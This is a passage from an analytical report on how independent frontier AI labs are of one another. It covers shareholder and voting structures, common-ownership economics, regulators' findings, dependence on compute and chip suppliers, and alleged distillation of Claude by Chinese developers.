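OpenAI has published less. In October 2025 it announced that Microsoft owned about 27% and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. New investors have since diluted those stakes. Nvidia had already joined an OpenAI funding round in October 2024, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion.

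Some investment funds also back more than one lab. Altimeter and Dragoneer, two backers that Anthropic (2026) quoted when it announced a funding round in May 2026, had both invested in OpenAI earlier. Google bought part of SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI lab. The index-fund companies BlackRock and Vanguard are among the largest shareholders of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Now that Anthropic is listed, their funds will normally buy its shares too.

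### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic separates profits from votes by issuing five classes of stock. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% on general matters |
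| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The founders therefore win any general vote if they agree, although they own only about a tenth of the company. They also choose the directors whom the trust does not. Amazon and Google together have a larger economic stake but cannot elect any directors. If either sells its Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and the buyer can vote, but all the Class A shares together still have less than half the votes.

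Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to balance profit against Anthropic's stated public purpose. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust picks most of the board, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust will take over once enough founders leave.

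Two provisions could give ordinary shareholders more say. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. In either case, funds that also own shares in Alphabet and Microsoft could decide a general vote, though the trust would still choose most of the board.

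OpenAI's foundation controls its for-profit company. Under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Microsoft had a larger economic stake at the time, but that stake did not give it this power.

The other three leading American labs also have controlling shareholders. Musk controls SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Diversified funds cannot outvote the people in charge at any of the five.

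### Why an investor might prefer less competition

Suppose one fund owns a tenth of each of two rival labs. If the first cuts its prices and takes customers from the second, the fund gains on one holding and loses on the other, and the lower prices reduce the labs' combined profit. The fund would be better off if neither lab competed very hard. It could encourage this without giving orders, by voting for managers who avoid price wars or supporting pay plans that don't reward beating the competition.

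If AI developers competed less hard, they could charge higher prices, release systems later or do smaller training runs. This would hurt customers, but it could reduce the risk of a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, if the labs used the extra time to test their systems.

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), developed a version of the HHI that takes such overlaps into account. It starts by working out how much weight the managers of one firm give to another firm's profits:

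weight of lab 1 on lab 2 = Σ (votes in lab 1 × profit share in lab 2) ÷ Σ (votes in lab 1 × profit share in lab 1)

The sums run over all the owners. A weight of 0 means that the managers of lab 1 ignore lab 2's profits, and a weight of 1 means that they value them as much as their own. The modified HHI, or MHHI, adds the weights to the ordinary index:

MHHI = HHI + Σ (share of firm j × share of firm k × weight of j on k)

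This sum runs over every pair of different firms, in both directions.

### Two labs and two investors

Consider two labs that each have half the market, with these owners:

| Owner | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Founder of lab 1 | 70% | 0% |
| Founder of lab 2 | 0% | 70% |
| Investor A | 20% | 10% |
| Investor B | 10% | 20% |

The ordinary HHI is 50² + 50² = 5,000. If every share carries a vote, the top of the fraction for lab 1 is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the bottom is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The weight is 0.04 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.074, so lab 1's managers value a dollar of lab 2's profit at about 7 cents. Lab 2 gives lab 1 the same weight. The MHHI is then 5,000 + 2 × (50 × 50 × 0.074), or about 5,370, which is 370 points above the HHI. The effective number of labs falls from 2 to 1.86.

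If the founders hold all the votes, the investors drop out of both sums. The founder of lab 1 owns none of lab 2, so the weight is 0 and the MHHI equals the HHI. Anthropic's structure is close to this case with respect to outside investors.

The result is sensitive to the size of the stakes. If the two investors owned 40% and 20% of each lab instead of 20% and 10%, leaving each founder 40%, the weight would be 0.44 and the MHHI would exceed the HHI by about 2,220 points, whereas a full merger would raise the HHI by 5,000.

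The formula can also exaggerate the influence of diversified investors. Suppose two funds each own 5% of both labs, and the other 90% of each lab belongs to thousands of small shareholders with no stake in its rival. The small holdings add almost nothing once squared, so the weight is close to 1. The MHHI then treats the labs almost as if they had merged, even though the two funds together own only 10% of each.

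The trust poses a different problem because it controls votes but has no claim on profits. If it were the only body in control, both sums would be zero and the weight would be undefined. O'Brien and Salop assume that whoever controls a firm wants money from it, but a trustee who cares about safety may want a rival to succeed, or to slow down, for reasons unrelated to ownership.

### When the investor is also a rival

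A stake without votes still weakens competition if the investor is a competitor. Google has no say in Anthropic's decisions, but it controls Gemini and receives 13.4% of whatever Anthropic earns for its owners. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google gets some of the lost profit back, so it has slightly less reason to compete for that customer. Anthropic's founders have as much reason to compete as before.

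If Google and Anthropic were the only two labs and equal in size, Google's weight on Anthropic would be 0.134, and the MHHI would exceed the HHI by 50 × 50 × 0.134, or 335 points, almost as much as in the example where the investors vote. With the five American labs' shares of computing capacity at the end of 2025, the MHHI would exceed the HHI of about 2,220 by only about 67 points. Counting the money Google makes by renting chips to Anthropic would increase the difference.

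Amazon is in a similar position, since its Nova models compete with Claude. Its incentive to compete less hard with Anthropic would grow if it converted the rest of its notes into stock.

These numbers come from an economic model in which firms decide how much to produce and care only about profit. Executives at Google may care more about having the best AI model than about recovering 13 cents on each dollar that Anthropic earns. The economic model still shows the direction of their financial incentive.

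### Evidence from other industries

The best-known test of the theory is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), in which José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on American air routes with the degree of common ownership among the airlines flying them. Prices were about 3–7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. Ownership might be related to prices for other reasons, so Azar and his colleagues also looked at BlackRock's purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors in 2009. The purchase changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to air travel, and prices rose more on routes where it increased common ownership.

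Other economists disputed this. The MHHI depends on the airlines' market shares as well as their ownership, and market shares change with prices. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the correlation came from the market shares, not the ownership data. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), O'Brien himself, with Kennedy and other colleagues, found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) reached a similar result for breakfast cereal, whose prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies taking account of their shareholders' other holdings.

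Drug start-ups are a closer comparison to AI developers, because venture investors often sit on boards and decide whether a company gets its next funding round. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), found that venture investors with stakes in competing drug start-ups held back projects and withheld funding at the one that was behind. This avoids paying for the same research twice, but it also removes a competitor. If it happened in AI, the number of developers would fall as trailing labs dropped out, while the leaders would compete as hard as ever.

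None of this evidence settles what happens at frontier AI developers, because their main outside owners have few votes and many other dealings with them. The airline owners were mostly funds that could vote their shares but did no other business with the airlines.

### What the regulators found

Regulators have seen internal documents about these partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, uses documents submitted up to September 2024. The FTC's staff had to conceal confidential details, so they usually wrote that "at least one" partnership had a given feature without identifying it. Their main findings about influence and information were:

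- **Consultation.** At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- **Product launches.** At least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model itself before it was available on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a much better version for its own customers.
- **Business data.** One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and news about the developer's customers.
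- **Technology.** Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, and some let engineers from one company work inside the other.

Board seats mattered less by then. One person had earlier served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years, but Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024.

The documents also show that an investment can replace a competing project. Executives at one cloud company agreed that spending twice on generative AI made little sense when they had already invested in a developer. Another company saw its partnership as a temporary arrangement until its own models were competitive. When an investor decides not to build a frontier model, the count is lower even if the developer it backs stays fully independent.

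The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of this broke the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, as the law firm Troutman (2025) notes.

British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy, and outright voting control. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but could not determine OpenAI's policy. It therefore did not treat the partnership as a merger.

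Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were modest. Its vetoes were mostly those any large financial investor would want, and it could not appoint a director. Its influence came from being OpenAI's largest funder, supplying computing power, and holding an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with another software company, and the project did not go ahead. OpenAI also talked to Microsoft about putting ChatGPT on Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have accepted that deal.

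OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence it, and later gave the CMA examples of Microsoft using its leverage. By then OpenAI was seeking a restructuring that needed Microsoft's cooperation, so it had a reason to emphasise that leverage. But Microsoft acknowledged that it had material influence, and the CMA found support for this in both companies' internal documents.

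### Are the investors hedging or steering?

The investors' behaviour towards Anthropic fits hedging quite well. A cloud company does not know which lab will win, so stakes in several protect it against backing the wrong one. Amazon and Google accepted stock without votes and limits on how much they could own. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to contracts published with the S-1 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A rival that wanted Anthropic to compete less would be unlikely to pay it more for winning customers, some of whom might otherwise have bought Gemini.

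Nvidia has even less reason to want the labs to compete less. It sells chips to most of the labs it invests in, so it gains when they race to build bigger data centres. The steep fall in the OECD's price index also suggests that competition has been intense while these stakes were growing. Prices might have fallen further without shared investors, but there is no sign of a general agreement to hold back.

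The argument that investors can steer developers rests on the influence they have without votes. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Within days, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. The board reinstated him, and most of its members were replaced. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. It also credited his executives and the large majority of employees who threatened to resign, and concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive the events. But the episode shows that an outside investor with money and computing power can help overturn a board's decision even when nobody disputes the board's legal authority.

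Keeping information from investors is harder than limiting their votes. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms there. It also warns in its prospectus that they may learn things that help their competing products, and may prioritize their own needs or those of rivals they have invested in. Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that any of this has happened. Former FTC chair Lina Khan, who opened the agency's study, said in November that the stakes create the kind of deep conflicts that worried regulators.

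Shared investment could also make a developer less willing to report a rival's wrongdoing. If Google revealed a serious safety problem at Anthropic and Anthropic's share price fell 10%, Google would lose about $15 billion on paper, though it might win some of Anthropic's customers. An OpenAI executive with the same evidence would face no such loss, so for this purpose OpenAI is a more independent check on Anthropic than Google is, even though Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

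An investor also has less leverage over a lab that could do without it. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft when it raised money from Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others in 2024, and the CMA gave this some weight in finding that Microsoft did not control the company. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1, by Mowshowitz's reading, so it could refuse most demands from any one shareholder. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would have to renegotiate with companies that are its landlords, lenders and shareholders at once, and its founders' 50.1% of the votes would not help much.

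## Who can cut off a developer's computing power?

A company that owns the chips a lab uses can hurt the lab faster than a shareholder can. Cloud companies own nearly all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and some of them, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, also build competing models. If a cloud company stopped renting to a lab, the lab would lose computing power it already uses. If a chip company stopped selling to it, the lab could keep using its existing chips but would get no more. There are fewer companies further up the supply chain, and a refusal by one of them would affect every leading American lab, though more slowly.

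### Using chips and owning them

Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity count the chips a lab uses, not the ones it owns. The difference is large at Google, which owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google DeepMind used about a third of Google's chips. The rest were not running yet, or went to cloud customers and other Google products such as advertising. The table shows the evidence for each estimate and who owns the chips.

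| Developer | Compute used, December 2025, millions of H100-equivalents (median) | Main evidence | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google's chips and the lab's likely share | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity | Mainly Amazon and Google |
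| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Meta's chips and the lab's likely share | Mainly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Size of its data centres | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it starts with electrical power:

compute used ≈ power capacity in megawatts × H100-equivalents per megawatt

OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. It uses mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's main estimate was that this much power could run 1.74 million chips. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million.

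Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity, so Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1,400 megawatts. Epoch allowed a wider margin of error because OpenAI might be biased. It estimated that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium chips, which do less work per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. Its estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, an average of 865 per megawatt. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo implies that it had about 74% as much power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

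For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns, then estimates what share was running and what share the lab used. For Google, this gives 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46, or about 1.58 million. The lab's share, 0.46, is largely guesswork and could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.67, which is why Google DeepMind's estimate is the most uncertain of the five.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. It also cites outside forecasts that each of the two labs would have 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more with the same power, that would mean roughly four times as much compute as a year earlier.

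OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so a lab that lost a supplier could in principle find others. But it would have to outbid customers who are already using the other chips, and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### SpaceX rents chips to its rivals

SpaceX has two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which xAI used to train Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of connection delays and mismatched chips. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Anthropic uses mainly to run Claude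 for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

SpaceX disclosed the terms on 20 May, in the prospectus for its share sale. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in both data centres, and either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total cost at nearly $45 billion.

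Musk had already written on X that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The programmer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, commented that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counts as harm, and that this creates a new supply risk for Anthropic. The passage in the prospectus does not mention this condition, which SpaceX hardly needed because it could give notice for any reason.

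The two companies have since made the deal much larger. Anthropic's October prospectus put it at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The 90-day clause remains, but neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other, so SpaceX cannot use it to take back any chips before about April 2027. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, so SpaceX probably wanted the option of using the chips itself.

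Google also rents from SpaceX. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that it pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, pays $150 million a month under a contract that runs through 2029. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at $6.3 billion. In November Musk said that Google wanted more capacity and, according to *Musk: Anthropic will 10 Gigawatt mehr Kapazität von SpaceX* (Seyfferth, 2026), that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts. That is about seven times Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Musk is selling the capacity, so he has a reason to talk up demand.

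### What the contracts do to the three competitors

Epoch AI rates Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. The deal therefore moved a lot of compute from a weaker competitor to a stronger one. SpaceXAI's loss may be temporary, because SpaceX also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a larger share than the US government, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX could therefore lose its largest customer if it exposed a serious safety problem in Claude. Anthropic might hesitate to criticise Grok because Musk could respond by giving notice to end its computing contract. There is no sign that either company has kept quiet about anything, but each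 is a less reliable check on the other than it was before May.

Google is in a much stronger position than Anthropic. It owns far more chips than it rents, so losing SpaceX's capacity would be an inconvenience. Anthropic depends on chips it rents from SpaceX and Google, two rivals that could gain customers if Claude became slow or unavailable. SpaceX needs Anthropic's money, but Google could do without either company.

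### Could a cloud company end a lab, or only slow it down?

If Anthropic paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received about 38% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power, since Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium for Colossus. At $3.1 billion a month, the bill would be $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Unless the compute it gets from other suppliers grows just as fast, Anthropic will depend on SpaceX more in 2027 than it does now.

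Losing a supplier takes a lab back to the amount of compute it had some time earlier. If its compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and it loses a share s of the total, then:

setback in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln 4

Losing 20% of its compute would set a developer back about two months, losing 38% about four months, and losing 80% about 14 months. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's Trainium chips provided about 46% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, so losing them would have set Anthropic back about five months. These are rough numbers, and capability may not follow compute so closely. But a delay of four or five months could move a leading lab out of the group within three months of the leader.

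Slowing a lab's research is easier than stopping its business. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Since about four-fifths of this spending went to research, Anthropic could lose a third of its compute and still serve all its customers by taking chips from its researchers, though this would delay its next model. OpenAI would have less room to do this, because it used only about half of its 2025 compute for research.

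A cut-off could still ruin a lab financially. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. It owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Chip leases could bring the total to $750 billion. (Forlini's total of $542–567 billion covers compute and infrastructure contracts that start between 2026 and 2031.) Anthropic's customers, however, can often leave with little or no notice. If one supplier cut Anthropic off and Claude became unreliable, some customers would leave, and Anthropic would have to pay its other suppliers from a smaller income. The danger depends on the timing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so it could have absorbed a fairly large loss.

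A small developer with one cloud provider lacks that protection. If Reflection AI gets most of its compute from SpaceX, SpaceX could stop Reflection's work altogether by refusing to supply it. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI also each depend on a single supplier, their parent company, which could end the lab by giving its chips to another part of the business. This doesn't make the labs less independent of one another, because each has a different parent.

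### Further up the supply chain

The cloud companies buy their chips from a few designers, which mostly rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest circuits on a chip. The table shows the number of main suppliers to the five American labs at each stage.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who would suffer if one refused | How soon |
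|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | At least nine, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX | The labs that rent from it | Within the notice period, or at once |
| Chip design | Four: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | Depends on the designer | Within months |
| Memory for AI chips | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | All five, partly | Within months |
| Chip manufacture | One: TSMC | All five | Within months, once existing stock ran out |
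| EUV machines | One: ASML | All five | Probably a year or more |

Among the chip designers, Nvidia matters most. If it refused to supply OpenAI or SpaceXAI, directly or through cloud companies, either lab would have great difficulty growing. Meta would be almost as badly off, since only about 20% of the compute it owns comes from AMD chips and nearly all the rest comes from Nvidia chips. Google would suffer least, because its own TPU chips provide about three-quarters of its compute. Anthropic would be in between, because it uses Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips.

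If Nvidia refused to sell to a lab, the lab would still have the chips already running in its data centres, but it would fall behind as its rivals added more. If those rivals quadrupled their compute every year, a lab that started level with them would have half as much as each of them after six months and a quarter as much after a year. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could also set a lab back without refusing to sell to it, by delivering to the lab's competitors first.

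TSMC makes the main AI chips of all four designers. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a designer would have to adapt its chip to their production methods, which would probably take a year or more. So if TSMC stopped production, the computing power of all five labs would stop growing at about the same time, and their ranking would change little. Chinese developers that use Huawei's chips would be less affected because the Chinese company SMIC makes many of those chips, but export controls already limit these developers' access to Nvidia's best products.

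ASML's refusal would take even longer to have an effect. TSMC could keep using its existing machines for as long as it could maintain them, but it would struggle to expand. ASML and TSMC also have little practical way to pressure a single lab, since neither sells to labs directly. The greater danger is that an earthquake, a blockade of Taiwan or a government order stops their output for everyone, which would be a common-cause failure for the five labs. Nvidia and the cloud companies, by contrast, can also single out one lab and influence it by threatening to refuse supply.

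### Does diversification protect a lab?

Anthropic has tried harder than most developers to avoid depending on one supplier. It rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, and has built software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says this gives it more room for error than a smaller lab.

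Using several cloud companies protects a lab against a refusal by any one of them, but as the labs add suppliers, they also share more of them. OpenAI used to rely mainly on Microsoft and has since signed deals with CoreWeave, Oracle, Google and Amazon. Anthropic started with Amazon and Google and has added Microsoft and CoreWeave. Four cloud companies now serve both labs, so a single accident is more likely than before to affect both.

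Using several types of chips can make a developer less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on a particular cloud company. Nvidia chips are available from almost any cloud company, so OpenAI can change its cloud provider fairly easily but cannot easily leave Nvidia. Anthropic is less dependent on Nvidia, but it can hardly rent large numbers of Trainium chips from anyone except Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium chips equal to about 470,000 H100s for Anthropic at the end of 2025, nearly 40% of the lab's total computing power. A long power failure there could have done as much damage as a major supplier refusing to serve Anthropic. TSMC also makes all the types of chips Anthropic uses.

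Long contracts give less security than their length suggests. The SpaceX agreements run to 2029, but either side can end them long before then. A supplier with no right to end a contract could still break it, and a court might award the lab money months or years later instead of the chips it needed. Suppliers can also deliver late. Morningstar's analyst distinguishes capacity that a lab has under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. Outsiders can't easily tell which contracts matter most. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals.

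Developers' strongest protection against being cut off may be that their suppliers need the money. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI will be worth about $4.2 billion a month at full delivery, and Anthropic will pay about three-quarters of that. OpenAI almost certainly provided about 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. Amazon may need Anthropic just as much, because Anthropic used more than half of all Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's rough calculation, and few other customers could take them over quickly.

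This protection is weaker when compute is scarce. If Google does want more of SpaceX's capacity, SpaceX could replace much of Anthropic's rent fairly soon after giving notice, because Colossus uses Nvidia chips, which most labs can use. The prospect of losing revenue also does little to deter an owner who acts for non-financial reasons. Musk's stated reason for reclaiming the chips was harm to humanity, and he holds about 82% of the votes, so he would not need other shareholders to accept the lost revenue.

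Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the sites, arrange the power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment from them for five years for $125.2 billion. Forlini reports that Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Anthropic should then have more control over which chips it uses and who else can use them. But it will still need new chips from the same few manufacturers, and if it falls behind on its payments, its creditors could include Google and Amazon, two of the competitors it wants to depend on less.

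## Is a developer independent if it trains on a rival's outputs or starts from open weights?

A lab that owns its chips and has no outside shareholders can still get much of its models' ability from a rival, by training on the rival's outputs or starting from weights that another company published. Customers can count it as a separate seller because it sets its own prices and decides what to release. It is harder to establish whether the lab could keep up with the frontier without the rival.

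### How distillation transfers ability

To distil a model, a developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks or science questions, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the replies. After discarding the bad replies, it trains its own model, the student, to predict each remaining one piece by piece, as a base model learns from ordinary text. The student then gives replies similar to the teacher's, even to new prompts.

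In distillation's original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student copies the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Suppose the teacher gives "cold" a 70% chance, "icy" 20% and "wet" 10%. The student learns all three figures from one example. A company that sells access to a model normally shows only the word the model chose, so a rival needs many more examples to learn as much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

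The most useful replies include the reasoning the teacher model writes out before its answer. Several developers now hide or summarise this reasoning, partly to stop rivals from training on it. A teacher can also grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for it, which helps the student without having it copy the teacher.

Labs routinely distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers compressing large models into small ones and merging several specialised models into one.

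Distillation provides only part of a modern model. The student still needs a base training run and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. Most of the cost of reinforcement learning comes from generating the model's own attempts, and Lambert points out that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

### How further training on open weights differs

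A company that starts from open weights skips the base training run. It downloads the finished model, including knowledge that no set of prompts would have extracted, and continues training on its own data. It never has to contact the publisher again, but it is stuck with the publisher's choices of size and design and usually cannot repeat the base run.

| | Distiller | Company that trains open weights further |
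|---|---|---|
| What it takes | Answers, and sometimes reasoning or grades | The complete model |
| What it does itself | Base run and reinforcement learning | Further training only |
| What the source can stop | New answers | New releases |
| What it keeps after a cut-off | Its own weights and every stored answer | The downloaded weights |

Both can inherit flaws from the source, but a distiller has a base model of its own and knows how to build another.

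### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the labs used resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. It attributed the traffic to particular labs using IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

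In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven labs. The figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the labs.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges, February disclosure | Alleged exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
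| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | | no figure | |

The totals also depend on what Anthropic could detect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic told US senators of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. This figure is five times higher than the earlier one, and the periods partly overlap, so either the traffic surged or Anthropic had missed much of it.

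Some of the September allegations go beyond distillation. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic over ten days and passed off Claude's replies as those of its own Kimi models. If so, Moonshot was reselling Claude for those requests and was not a separate developer. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to build its training infrastructure and research model designs, which would make it dependent on a rival for research labour as well as training data.

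American officials make a stronger claim. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the models the advisory described as targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

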